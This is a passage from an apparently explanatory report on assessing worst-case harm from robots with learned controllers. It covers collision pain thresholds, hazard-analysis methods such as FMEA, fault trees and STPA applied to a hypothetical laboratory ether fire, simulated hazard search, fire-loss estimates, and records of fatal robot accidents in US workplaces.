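ISO sets the limits for contacts shorter than half a second at no less than twice those for sustained pressing. Between 2015 and 2019, Behrens and Pliske tested that rule on 112 volunteers, including the 11 above. They measured slow pressing with a Mainz-type machine and impacts with a pendulum that weighed roughly 6 or 16 kg. The pendulum swung against a fastened body part, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before the blow.

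People tolerated more force in a blow than in slow pressing at all 28 points tested, as ISO assumed. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the index finger, and was 1.2 at the breastbone. It reached 2 at only 11 points, eight of them on the hand.

*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on 37 men aged 19 to 32, but with the body part free to move. The pendulum weighed about 13 kg and struck at 0.8 to 2 m/s, with either a rounded cylinder or a narrower wedge on its face. The table compares the ISO limits for brief impacts with the third-quartile pain thresholds from both groups.

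| Body part | ISO limit | Behrens and Pliske, body part fastened | Han and colleagues, body part free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm (deltoid) | 300 N | 130 N | 272 N (cylinder), 168 N (wedge) |
| Thigh | 440 N | 220 N | 311 N (cylinder), 255 N (wedge) |
| Chest (breastbone) | 280 N | 110 N | Not tested |
| Back of the hand | 280 N | 250–320 N | Not tested |

ISO's limit for the hand agrees well with the measurements. Its chest limit is too high to be a pain limit, since the highest breastbone pain threshold in the Magdeburg data was 240 N. Han and colleagues describe ISO's impact limits as related to the onset of injury, which fits the limits' origin in the insurers' recommendations. A blow to the chest may therefore still hurt even if it stays within the 280 N used in the worked example.

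The two groups' results also differ by up to a factor of two. Han and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fastening and the size of the contact area, because the Magdeburg pendulum struck with a foam pad only 3 cm wide. A single force limit per body part cannot account for fastening or contact area.

People within each group differ just as much. When the cylinder struck the upper arm, one of the 37 men first felt pain at 134 N and another at 509 N. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that pain at a single body point began at pressures from 6 to 127 N/cm².

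### Crash-test dummies and the clamped head

Volunteer tests stop at pain or, at most, slight bruising, so they provide no data on concussion or broken bones. To study those injuries, Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) drove robots into car crash-test dummies. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), Kirschner, Yang and colleagues searched for injury studies in which the body part was free to move. They found only three that covered more than pain. Two of these were DLR studies from 2008 and 2009 on severe injuries to the head, neck and chest.

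The usual score for a blow to a dummy's head is the Head Injury Criterion, which estimates the risk of brain injury from the head's acceleration *a*, in multiples of gravity:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × [average of *a* between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

The times are in seconds, and engineers choose the interval that gives the highest score. US car-safety rules allow a score of up to 700 over 15 milliseconds.

The two-mass model gives rough estimates of a robot's scores. For a 4.4 kg head, a contact stiffness of 150 N/mm and the arm from the worked example, which has an effective mass of 12 kg, the calculated score at 2 m/s is about 36. An infinitely heavy robot at the same speed would score only about 61, because the head moves away however heavy the robot is. Speed matters far more than the robot's mass, since the score grows with speed to the power 2.5. At 5 m/s, the two scores rise to about 350 and 610.

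A blow with a low Head Injury Criterion score can still do harm, because the criterion does not measure damage to skin or to the bones of the face. At 2 m/s, the model gives a peak force of about 1,390 N on the forehead, more than ten times the 130 N at which most of the Magdeburg volunteers had felt pain.

If the head is against a wall and can't move away, the peak force from the 12 kg arm roughly doubles to 2,680 N. The head hardly accelerates, so its injury score stays close to zero. An assessor who relied on the score would rate the worse collision as safer. Clamped contact therefore needs a criterion based on force or on how far the body part is compressed.

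For the chest, the difference between free and clamped impacts depends on the robot's mass. In the model, the force on a free chest at 2 m/s never exceeds 2,000 N, however heavy the robot is, while the force on a clamped chest keeps rising with the robot's mass. The 12 kg arm produces 961 N on a free chest and 1,095 N on a clamped one. A large industrial robot with an effective mass of 500 kg would produce about 1,900 N and 7,100 N. The tissue model is unreliable at such loads, but clamping would still raise the force because a trapped body cannot recoil. Kirschner and colleagues cite DLR's work when they treat clamping as the worst case, and add that the body part may stay trapped after the blow.

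### Edges and points

ISO's pain limits apply to blunt surfaces with a contact area of at least 1 cm², but robots also carry screwdrivers, circuit boards and, in a kitchen, knives. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped weights onto animal tissue to find out what such objects do to a clamped hand. They struck pigs' dew claws, which resemble human fingers, 351 times and chicken drumsticks 117 times. The weights ranged from about 0.5 to 8 kg and fell at 0.2 to 2 m/s. Each ended in a right-angled edge, a pointed corner or a sheet 1.5 mm thick.

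The pointed corner cut pig skin at an average of 496 N and chicken skin at 78 N. Pig skin is 1 to 6 mm thick, and the heat treatment at slaughter toughens it. Chicken skin is 0.6 to 1.5 mm thick. The skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 mm thick, so its resistance probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between the two.

Thumm and colleagues conclude from this study that ISO's limits are too high to prevent skin damage from sharp clamped contact. The chicken results support this conclusion, because all three shapes cut the skin at average forces below 100 N, and ISO allows 140 N on a clamped hand even for sustained pressing. The pig results are less clear. Average cutting forces ranged from 496 to 1,279 N, all above the 280 N limit for a brief impact, but individual values varied so much that some cuts may have happened below that limit. The chicken results are reason enough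 not to use a blunt-contact limit for an edge in a worst-case analysis.

Kirschner and colleagues suggest controlling speed and effective mass instead. They had a robot push a screwdriver at 0.1 m/s and a circuit board at 0.2 m/s into a clamped pig claw, with effective masses of 1.5 and 1.9 kg. The 29 successful contacts left imprints but no cuts. But they had chosen an arm posture with an especially low effective mass, and a learned controller might not choose that posture.

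To test free contact, Kirschner and colleagues built two pendulums. One carried the pig tissue and could swing away, and the other, with an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kg, carried the same three shapes. They ran 720 impacts at up to 2 m/s, and 333 of them cut the skin. Another 19 reached tendon or bone, but none broke a bone completely, although some of the clamped impacts had. The next table gives the share of impacts that cut the skin when the tissue pendulum had an effective mass of 6.4 kg.

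| Shape | Up to 2 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angled edge | 32% | 8% | 0% |
| Pointed corner | 63% | 32% | 17% |
| Thin sheet | 40% | 6% | 0% |

With a lighter tissue pendulum of 2.6 kg, no shape cut the skin at speeds up to 0.5 m/s. ISO assigns a hand a mass of only 0.6 kg, so a hand on its own would be pushed aside more easily than the pendulum. A hand with a person's weight behind it would not move so easily, and in that case a speed limit of 0.5 m/s does not rule out a cut from a pointed object.

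Thumm and colleagues summarise the two studies as showing that critical skin injuries occur at 5 to 20 times the impact speed when the hand is free to move. Kirschner and colleagues themselves say only that the masses and speeds that caused injury were more than twice as high. Both studies covered speeds from about 0.2 to 2 m/s, so neither could have directly observed a ratio much above ten. They also repeated each condition only a few times, and the researchers did not attempt statistical tests. A factor of two is the safer reading, and it applies only where the assessor can show that nothing solid is behind the hand.

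### Measuring a real robot

To check whether a finished robot cell meets the limits, the installer has the robot hit a measuring device instead of a volunteer. The device has a force sensor behind a spring, a rubber pad in front and a thin film that records pressure. The spring imitates the stiffness of the body part, so a test for the hand needs a stiffer spring than a test for the chest.

The risk assessment identifies the places where the robot could hit or trap someone. At each of them, the installer fixes the device to something solid, runs the robot into it and records the force over time. The installer then compares the peak force in the first half second with the impact limit, and the force that remains afterwards with the limit for sustained pressing. The film shows whether an edge concentrates the load. If a value is too high, the installer slows the robot or changes the tool and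 measures again.

A device that cannot move measures the force on a clamped body part. In the two-mass model, the force on a free body part is the clamped force multiplied by √(m_H/(m_R + m_H)). For the 12 kg arm, this factor is 0.22 for a hand and 0.88 for a chest, so a reading of 500 N would correspond to about 110 N on a free hand.

Pressure film measures short impacts poorly. Han and colleagues fitted a film to their pendulum but discarded all its data, because the film did not cover the curved surface evenly and probably responded too slowly to catch the peaks. Behrens and Pliske had to estimate the pressure at the corners of their plunger, which their film did not reach. The force readings are therefore more trustworthy than the pressure readings, although pressure matters more for edges.

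Measurement is also slow and expensive. Kirschner and colleagues note that production has to stop for new measurements each time someone changes the application. A robot with a learned controller has no fixed program to replay, and repeating the tests after every retraining would be impractical. The installer can avoid both problems by testing the most severe collision that the independent limits permit: the highest speed, the heaviest load, the sharpest tool and the posture with the largest effective mass. Those results stay valid after retraining.

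### Who was not tested

Pain is a convenient limit because researchers can measure it on living people without harming them, but its relation to injury is less certain. DGUV says that pain thresholds generally lie close to the onset of injury, while Behrens and Pliske found that the forces causing pain were significantly lower than those that can cause severe injury. These findings can both be true because a bruise takes much less force than a fracture. Design World reports that in an earlier Fraunhofer pilot, which an ethics committee had approved, testing ended at the first sign of swelling or bruising, or at the pain threshold. Initial findings from volunteer studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the limits for the onset of pain. Researchers cannot ethically break a volunteer's bones, so they estimate serious injury using animals, cadavers, dummies and calculations.

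The volunteer tests left out most of the people a home robot might hurt. The Mainz volunteers were healthy, and the Magdeburg team accepted only people of working age whom a physician had cleared. Han and colleagues excluded people with conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure or asthma, and tested no women because too few applied. Before the Mainz study, DGUV had commissioned literature surveys on how diseases and medicines affect the body's resistance to such loads, but the tests did not include patients.

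Almost none of this research covers children. The overview by Kirschner and colleagues includes one study of how mobile robots might injure children, with estimates based on car accidents. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that vulnerable people need separate evidence, and give the example of a robot working near a premature infant's head or airway.

The tests also leave out parts of the body. The 29 points include the forehead, temple and chewing muscle, but not the eyes, nose or throat. In Magdeburg, physicians ruled out testing the neck muscle because a load on the nerves there could make a volunteer faint and fall, so Behrens and Pliske estimated its limits from the chewing muscle. Han and colleagues avoided the hand and pelvis because of the risk of fractures.

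The standard's limits are far above the force at which even some healthy adults feel pain. On the back of the weaker hand, the lowest impact threshold in the Magdeburg data was 46 N, a sixth of ISO's 280 N. To stay below 46 N, the 12 kg arm could move at only 0.22 m/s near a free hand, where ISO's limit allows 1.35 m/s, and at 0.05 m/s near a clamped one. Those speeds would protect the most sensitive volunteer from pain, but they might still be too fast for someone with brittle bones or on blood-thinning medicine, because both can lower the force that injures a person without changing the force that causes pain.

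A factory can partly manage this problem by choosing who works beside the robot, but a household cannot choose its members or visitors in that way. The scenarios therefore have to include a toddler or a frail grandparent unless something physically keeps them away. None of the experiments described here provides a force limit for either. An assessor can apply a large safety margin to the adult figures, but would have to set its size by judgement.

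The tests also left out falls. In the thigh tests by Han and colleagues, the volunteers held on to a support so the blow would not knock them over. An older person carrying a plate in each hand has no free hand to hold on with, so a push too gentle to hurt could knock them over and break a hip. A limit on contact force or pressure does not limit the harm from a fall, so the assessor has to treat falls as a separate scenario.

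## Searching for the worst scenario on paper and in simulation

Besides causing falls, a weak arm can do serious harm through the objects around it, as with the cleaning agents mentioned earlier. For example, it could open a gas tap, overheat a pan or set something alight.

*Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013) sorts robot hazards by where the dangerous energy comes from and what releases it. An object in the gripper counts as part of the robot, much as a workpiece counts as part of the application under ISO 10218. In other cases the energy is in the surroundings and the robot only releases it, such as by leaving a stove on or putting something flammable on a hot one. Ertle points out that a slow path with wide safety margins can still be hazardous in the wrong context.

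Tests of robot models can overlook this kind of harm. *SafeStage* (2026) describes a robot that has to move a coffee can onto a plate while the can is propping up a bottle. The can reaches the plate, but the bottle falls over during the move. A test that checks only the can's final position counts this as a success. *SafeStage* calls this outcome an "unsafe success".

### A dropped bottle of ether

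Suppose a small robot arm works at a bench in a university chemistry laboratory. A student tells it to move a half-litre glass bottle of diethyl ether, a very flammable solvent, from a rack to a tray. The AI model controlling the arm closes the gripper on the cap instead of the body of the bottle. The bottle slips, falls 30 cm and breaks. The ether evaporates quickly, and its vapour, which is heavier than air, spreads along the bench to a hotplate that someone left on. The vapour ignites while the student is leaning over the spill with a paper towel.

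Most dropped bottles would leave only broken glass and a strong smell. The worst credible injury is deep burns to the face, hands and airways, which can kill someone or leave them unable to work again. On the four-level scale in the Bureau of Indian Standards guide, such burns are catastrophic. The worst credible property loss is at least the whole laboratory, because a fire can reach other solvents on the shelves.

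The arm stayed within its force limits throughout. Half a litre of ether releases about 12 million joules when it burns, about half a million times the 24 joules that the 12 kg arm in the earlier collision example carried at 2 m/s. Making the arm lighter or slower would therefore hardly change the injury.

### Starting from broken parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a bottom-up method. Engineers list the parts of a system, write down how each could fail, and trace the effects. For the laboratory, part of the list might look like this:

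| Part | How it fails | Effect | Worst credible severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper motor | Loses force | Bottle drops and breaks | Catastrophic if the vapour ignites |
| Camera | Image freezes | Arm knocks the bottle over | Catastrophic if the vapour ignites |
| Hotplate thermostat | Sticks on | Plate gets hot enough to ignite vapour | Catastrophic if there is a spill |
| Extraction fan | Stops | Vapour builds up | Catastrophic if there is a spill and a spark |

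Teams often rank the rows by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. That can push a rare catastrophe down the list, so a worst-case analysis should rank them by severity.

Every severity in the table contains an "if", because engineers using FMEA normally consider one failure at a time, and a serious fire needs several things to go wrong together. The table also has no row for the example, where nothing was broken and the model chose a poor grasp.

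A fault tree deals better with combinations. The analyst starts from the harm and works down through its causes, joining them with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough:

- Burn injury = spill AND ignition AND person nearby
- Spill = bottle dropped OR bottle knocked over OR bottle opened and tipped
- Ignition = hotplate on OR spark OR open flame

If the causes joined by AND are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Suppose one transfer in 1,000 ends in a spill, something nearby could ignite the vapour one time in ten, and a person is close enough to be burned one time in five. The tree then gives one burn in 50,000 transfers.

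That figure is unreliable if the controller is arbitrary. The model that drops the bottle may also have switched on the hotplate a minute earlier, so the two events are not independent, and nobody has measured how often either happens. A more cautious analysis treats everything the controller could cause as certain. The spill and the ignition then each have a probability of 1, which leaves only the one-in-five chance that someone is nearby. The tree no longer gives a useful accident rate, but it still shows which causes the assessor must remove by means outside the model.

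### Starting from unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when nothing breaks. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that many safety problems now come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work correctly. STPA analysts therefore look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation.

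*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in five steps. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent, here burns and fire damage, and the states that could lead to them, such as ether vapour near a hot surface. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. In the laboratory, the student instructs the model, the model commands the arm, the arm moves the bottle, and the camera sends images back to the model.

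The third step is to go through the commands one by one. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the command "open the gripper", they could give this table:

| Problem with the command | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The arm holds the ether over the hotplate and does not let go when the student tries to take it |
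| Given when it should not be | The gripper opens in mid-air and the bottle falls |
| Wrong time or order | The gripper opens before the bottle touches the tray |
| Wrong duration | The gripper opens only partly, and the arm pulls the bottle over as it withdraws |

A command counts as unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The analyst can therefore assume the hotplate is on and the student is close by, without estimating how often this happens.

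In the fourth step, analysts ask why the model might give such a command. It may have learned from bottles with wide, firmly fixed caps, or the student's sleeve may be blocking the camera. In the last step, they turn the findings into requirements, such as keeping the hotplate unpowered while ether is on the bench. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives an example from aviation. Pilots may be unreliable at checking distances, so designers might add an automatic warning and then repeat the analysis with the warning system included. The analysts in the laboratory likewise need to repeat theirs with the power switch included, because the switch can also fail.

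The fourth step is difficult with a learned controller. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that a neural network has no separate control rules to inspect, and that checking every possible state and action quickly becomes unmanageable. Instead, they divide the task into phases and run experiments on each one. Their example is a delivery drone, with separate tests for navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. The conditions to vary include sensor noise, delays and winds of up to 40 mph. They say the method cannot give formal guarantees for an arbitrary neural network.

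For a worst-case bound, the third step matters more than the fourth, because an analyst can see that opening the gripper in mid-air is dangerous without knowing why the model would do it. Deciding which commands to list is harder. A vision-language-action model outputs a stream of small movements rather than commands such as "open the gripper", so the analyst has to group those movements into meaningful actions and may leave one out. The table above, for instance, leaves out throwing the bottle.

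### Do component-failure methods work for AI?

Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI systems. Engineers developed these methods for hardware, which fails at random and at rates they can measure, for example by testing many motors and calculating the average time to failure. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and will recur in the same conditions until someone changes it. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also objects that studying parts separately misses failures that emerge only from the whole system.

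Grimmeisen, Sautter and Morozov (2024), in *Concept*, agree that classical risk assessment cannot adequately describe a black-box controller, but they keep fault trees and update them from the robot's behaviour, a method they call dynamic risk assessment. Their example is an arm trained to carry a test tube from one place to another. Software records the arm's joint positions and speeds in simulation, and a neural network labels each part of the recording as a skill, such as moving, picking, carrying or placing.

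Another program then builds a fault tree for each skill from the hardware that skill uses. The failure probabilities can depend on how fast and how long each part runs. The program links the trees in a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of the robot moving from each skill to the next one or to a failed state. If the four skills had failure probabilities of 0.1, 1, 0.2 and 0.5 percent, the whole job would fail about 1.8 percent of the time. The assessor can rerun the calculation when a retrained model moves the arm differently.

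This is a good answer to the complaint that a single assessment goes out of date, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf's main objection. Grimmeisen and colleagues say their approach primarily addresses hardware failure, and present it as a concept, without experimental results. They plan to use large language models to find other kinds of failure. The data they describe also cover only the probability of failures, not their severity, so dropping a tube of water would give the same result as dropping a tube of acid.

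Khlaaf accepts component methods for hardware within a wider assessment of the whole system, and says that methods such as STPA are also necessary for studying complex interactions. Her objection to component methods is most convincing for failure rates of the model, which nobody can measure the way they measure the life of a motor. It is weaker against listing the effects of failures, because the assessor needs to know that a gripper that loses power will drop the bottle whichever model controls the arm.

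### Automating the search

All of these methods depend on people thinking of the right scenario. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used search algorithms to find dangerous scenarios in simulation. The algorithms control a simulated worker and search for actions that make the worker collide with a robot.

An example in the dissertation shows why this can help. A robot stops when a person enters a monitored zone, but stopping takes as long as a person needs to walk two steps. A person who walks straight towards the robot takes two steps through the zone, so the robot stops in time. A person who walks around and comes in from the side takes only one, and reaches the robot while it is still moving.

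To guide the search, Huck gives each moment of a simulation a risk score, *r*. One version is:

- *r* = 0 if the robot is moving slowly or standing still
- *r* = e^(−*d*) if the robot is moving faster and is a distance *d* from the person
- *r* = 1 + *F*/*F*_max if the moving robot touches the person with force *F*, where *F*_max is the limit for that body part.

The score rises as the worker gets closer to the robot, so the algorithm can learn from near misses. If the search recorded only whether a collision happened, it would have very little to learn from when collisions were rare.

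Huck tested the idea on six simulated robot cells with deliberate safety flaws. In one, a pressure-sensitive mat covered the front of the cell but not the sides. The algorithm could try 320 sequences of up to eight movements, choosing from 36 movements at each step. There are about 2.8 trillion possible sequences of eight. Random search failed to find the hazard in 7 of 60 runs, compared with 1 of 60 for the guided search. In a cell with two robots, the guided search needed 69 attempts on average and random search needed 174.

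The guided search failed only in the cell with the mat. The algorithm found that the worker could walk around the right side and touch the robot near its base, where it moved slowly and the force stayed below the limit. It kept returning to that collision and never found the harder one on the left. Huck knew the search had missed something only because he had put the flaw there himself, so an assessor with a real robot cell would not know.

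Random search sometimes works better than guided search. In a simulated assembly cell without safeguards, random search found more dangerous sequences. Guided search did better once a light curtain, which stops the robot when someone breaks a beam, had made collisions rare. The results also depend on how runs are scored. In a separate study with a mobile robot, a collision ended the run, so the algorithm learned to score more points by causing repeated near misses. This behaviour almost disappeared when Huck and his colleagues rewarded only the most dangerous moment of each run.

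Huck also tried combining simulation with an exhaustive search. He used a simplified model of the cell to list every sequence that might be dangerous, then simulated those sequences in detail. For the assembly cell without safeguards, the list contained 83 of the 366 possible sequences, and simulation confirmed that 45 of them were dangerous. But the earlier searches had found 11 dangerous sequences that were not on the list. In one, the worker reached for a part and accidentally pressed the robot's start button with an elbow. The simplified model did not include that possibility, so even a complete search of it could not have found the hazard. Huck adds that such a model is hard to build for a system containing a neural network.

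### Why a search cannot give an upper limit

A search finds bad cases, and the worst case it finds is a lower estimate of the true worst. In the notation used earlier, *H*(*u*, *s*) is the severity of the harm from commands *u* in scenario *s*, and *B* is a worst-case bound. If *T* is the set of combinations that someone has tested, then

largest *H* in *T* ≤ largest *H* possible ≤ *B*.

Further testing can uncover a worse outcome than those already found, but it cannot establish the worst outcome possible. If an accurate simulation produces a collision of 300 N, the worst possible force is at least 300 N. If the search produces no collision, the worst possible force is still unknown.

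A search can find only the kinds of harm that the simulator models. Huck's simulator calculated collision forces but did not include burning solvents, so the search could not have found the laboratory fire. He also varied only the person's behaviour. With an arbitrary controller, the search would have to vary the robot's commands too, and the number of combinations would be far larger.

Simulation is therefore most useful for finding mistakes in a safety design. Huck recommends using his techniques alongside existing methods, not instead of them, and says they are not yet ready for real-world use.

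### How insurers estimate the largest fire

Insurers instead assume that a fire has started and work out what could stop it. In an example from the documentation for aggregate, a software package for insurance calculations, the probable maximum loss for a large office building might be four to six floors, assuming that the critical protection systems work. If those systems are assumed to fail, the loss might be everything within the building's four walls, which is called the maximum foreseeable loss.

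Korn, an insurance broker, describes the second case in more detail in *6 Fire Loss Scenarios to Review Before It's Too Late* (2018). In this scenario, the sprinklers don't work, the fire brigade doesn't arrive, and the building contains as much combustible material as it ever will. The fire stops only at a substantial fire wall or a wide gap, or when it runs out of fuel. Korn excludes a plane landing on the building.

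The next table applies these ideas to the laboratory, with invented values that include the cost of interrupted work.

| Estimate | Assumption | What the fire destroys | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal loss | All protections work | Robot and bench | €0.2 million |
| Probable maximum loss | One sprinkler valve is closed | Laboratory | €3 million |
| Maximum foreseeable loss, with a fire wall | Sprinklers and fire brigade both fail | One wing of the building | €12 million |
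| Maximum foreseeable loss, without a fire wall | Sprinklers and fire brigade both fail | Whole building | €60 million |

The table follows Korn, who assumes one impaired sprinkler system for the probable maximum loss. The aggregate documentation assumes everything works, which Korn calls the normal loss. Such disagreements are common. McGuinness, in *Is "Probable Maximum Loss" (PML) a Useful Concept?*, collected definitions from more than a hundred underwriters and executives over four years and found no two that fully agreed. WTW's *The great confusion in loss estimation* (2022) lists nine commonly used terms, and "PML" can stand for either "probable" or "possible" maximum loss. A safety assessment should therefore state which protections it assumes will work, not just give the abbreviation.

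The maximum foreseeable loss is the closest of these estimates to a worst-case bound, because it doesn't rely on any device working when needed. It also doesn't depend on the strength of the arm or the model that controls it, so a student with a match could cause the same €60 million loss. The robot changes the figure only if it brings more fuel into the building or weakens a barrier, for example if someone wedges open a fire door to let a mobile robot through. *Insurance Perspective* lists very dense storage and a lack of aisles for firefighters among the fire risks in some robotic warehouses.

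The same approach is useful for injuries. If the fire could spread through a whole wing, the assessor has to consider everyone who might be in that wing, including people who have never seen the robot.

### Limits on objects, heat and reach

Ertle uses a "hazard triangle" to explain how to prevent such accidents. An accident needs a source of harm, something that sets it off, and a person or thing to be harmed, so removing any one of these prevents it.

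In the laboratory, the most reliable measure is to remove the ether. If the work requires ether, replacing the half-litre bottle with a 50 ml one cuts the stored energy to a tenth. A kitchen can keep its knives in a locked drawer. These restrictions have to be physical because a worst-case bound cannot assume that the model will avoid dangerous objects, even if it recognises them well in benchmarks.

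Removing objects also reduces the number of combinations to check. Going from thirty chemicals to ten, for example, cuts the number of possible pairs from 435 to 45. Khlaaf recommends that developers define an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. She argues that without one, general-purpose models have so many possible uses that nobody can assess their risks. For the laboratory, the description could list the permitted chemicals, the largest volume of each, the highest surface temperature and the people who may be in the room. Locks and separate power controls can then enforce part of that list.

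Mechanical stops can keep the arm away from shelves, taps and switches, but the danger zone is larger than the arm's reach. An arm that releases a bottle at 2 m/s from a height of 1.5 m can throw it about 1.2 m. With a reach of 0.85 m, the bottle could land about 2 m from the base of the arm. At 5 m/s, the fastest UR10e preset mentioned earlier, it could land about 4.6 m from the base. These figures ignore bouncing and splashing, and ether vapour can travel further. A hotplate should therefore be in another room or behind a barrier that stops the vapour, not just outside the arm's reach.

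The emergency stop button should also cut the heat and shut off any gas, because stopping the arm does not cool a hotplate or close a tap. The gripper should stay closed when it loses power, since otherwise an emergency stop could make it drop the bottle. It also needs a manual release, because a closed gripper can trap a hand.

The most effective measure for protecting property in the example is the fire wall, which reduces the maximum foreseeable loss from €60 million to €12 million. The wall needs no sensors or software, but it works only if its doors are shut. Keeping the other solvents in a closed cabinet that the arm cannot open also limits how much fuel a fire can reach.

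Some of these limits make the robot less useful. If the laboratory bans the arm from handling ether, a person has to carry the bottle and could also drop it. The assessor should compare the two arrangements before deciding that the ban makes the laboratory safer.

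## What accident records and incident reports show

Accident records describe harm that has already happened, unlike the invented laboratory fire, so they can show whether assessors are considering the right scenarios. The first person recorded as killed by a robot in the United States was Robert Williams, who worked at a Ford plant in Michigan. On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system had a fault, and his employer asked him to fetch parts by hand. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), he climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. No one found his body for half an hour.

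In many later deaths, too, something went wrong with an automated system, and a person went in to deal with it while the robot still had power.

### Deaths and severe injuries in US workplaces

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths over those 26 years. Layne worked at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. He searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

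| Feature of the accident | Deaths (of 41) |
|---|---|
| The robot was stationary, such as an arm bolted to the floor | 34 |
| The robot touched the victim while moving under its own power | 32 |
| Equipment or objects caught or compressed the victim | 25 |
| Someone was doing maintenance on the robot | 24 |

The typical death therefore involved a stationary robot, maintenance work and a trapped victim. Layne doesn't say how many deaths had all three features, but at least four did, because eleven victims died caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning and only seven of the 41 deaths involved mobile robots.

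In 12 of the 17 descriptions that specify the kind of maintenance, it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Most of the deaths (32) occurred in manufacturing, and 12 of those were at makers of vehicles and other transport equipment.

Severe injuries that people survive differ somewhat from fatal ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace: An analysis of OSHA Severe Injury Reports* (2024) counts 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022 in reports that employers sent to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

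The finger amputations matter for the choice of safeguards. A sensor that detects a person's torso may miss a hand reaching into the machine, and the study recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities. An assessor has to look for gaps that fit a finger as well as gaps that fit a body.

### Why maintenance is so dangerous

A stopped robot may only be waiting for a sensor signal or a button press. In June 2016, a 20-year-old machine operator and three co-workers at an Alabama car-parts factory entered a robot cell to clear a sensor fault. A robot restarted and crushed the operator. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) reports that the employer had to pay $1.3 million in penalties.

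SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a similar death on 2 December 2024. An 18-year-old went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. A co-worker who didn't know anyone was inside then reset the machine from the control panel. Evidently nothing prevented a restart while someone was still in the enclosure.

Layne recommends shutting off all power and using lockout, in which workers put their own padlock on the power switch or gate so that nobody else can restart the machine. In a Michigan case that Michigan State University investigated, a worker who had not put his lock on the gate key was kneeling in front of a parts rack when a transfer robot started up. His co-workers tried to move the robot off him with its handheld controller but could not. Svarny and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in tests, where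 some arms stayed in place after a clamped impact. A rescue plan therefore needs a way to move the arm without its normal controls.

Safety equipment can also trap people. In 1984 a robot pinned a die-cast operator against a steel post. Installers used such posts to limit how far an arm could swing if it went out of control, but CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* warns that they can create "man-sized pinch points". The investigators also thought the victim's behaviour may have been the major factor. That judgement is of little use in a worst-case analysis, because workers have entered live robot cells often enough that an assessor has to treat such entry as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

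Given these cases, the assessor of a fenced robot should assume that someone may be inside the fence when the robot starts, unless a lock or presence sensor independent of the learned controller prevents it.

### The death on 29 March 2018

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's summary of an accident that began with another faulty sensor. A 63-year-old employee entered a robot cell to troubleshoot and adjust the sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment, wanting to watch the robots move and confirm the problem was gone.

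The three robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the employee entered one robot's work area, or pod. The robot moved downwards, struck the employee's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts in position. A probe on the jig pierced the employee's skull, and the employee died.

Nothing in the summary suggests that the robot malfunctioned. It seems to have been running its normal cycle, but the person was standing in a different place. The next table shows what an assessor could have learned from a force calculation and what required studying the job and the surroundings.

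| Step | Force calculation | Study of the job and surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| The operator restarts the robots | No information | Someone checking a repair needs to see the robots move |
| The employee enters the pod | No information | A person can get into the pod during a cycle |
| The robot strikes the head | Peak force, if the speed and effective mass are known | A head can be underneath the arm |
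| The robot pushes the head onto the jig | Clamping force, if the assessor already knows the head can be trapped | The jig is below the moving arm |
| The probe pierces the skull | Little, because the usual limits are for blunt contact | The jig has a probe that can pierce a person |

OSHA's summary includes no speed, mass or force, so nobody can reconstruct the blow from it. The 12 kg arm from the earlier calculations can still show why the jig mattered. At 0.25 m/s, the standard's reduced speed, the two-mass model gives a peak force of about 335 N on a clamped head. That force produces a pressure of 335 N/cm² over 1 cm², but about 10,700 N/cm², or 32 times as much, on a point 2 mm across. The 2 mm is assumed, and a sharp point would meet less resistance than the model's blunt contact, but the increase in pressure comes entirely from the jig, which isn't part of the robot.

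A padded arm would therefore have helped little. A cover over the probe during test runs might have prevented the fatal wound, and watching from outside the fence would have prevented the contact. Lockout alone couldn't have protected the employee, who needed the robots to move.

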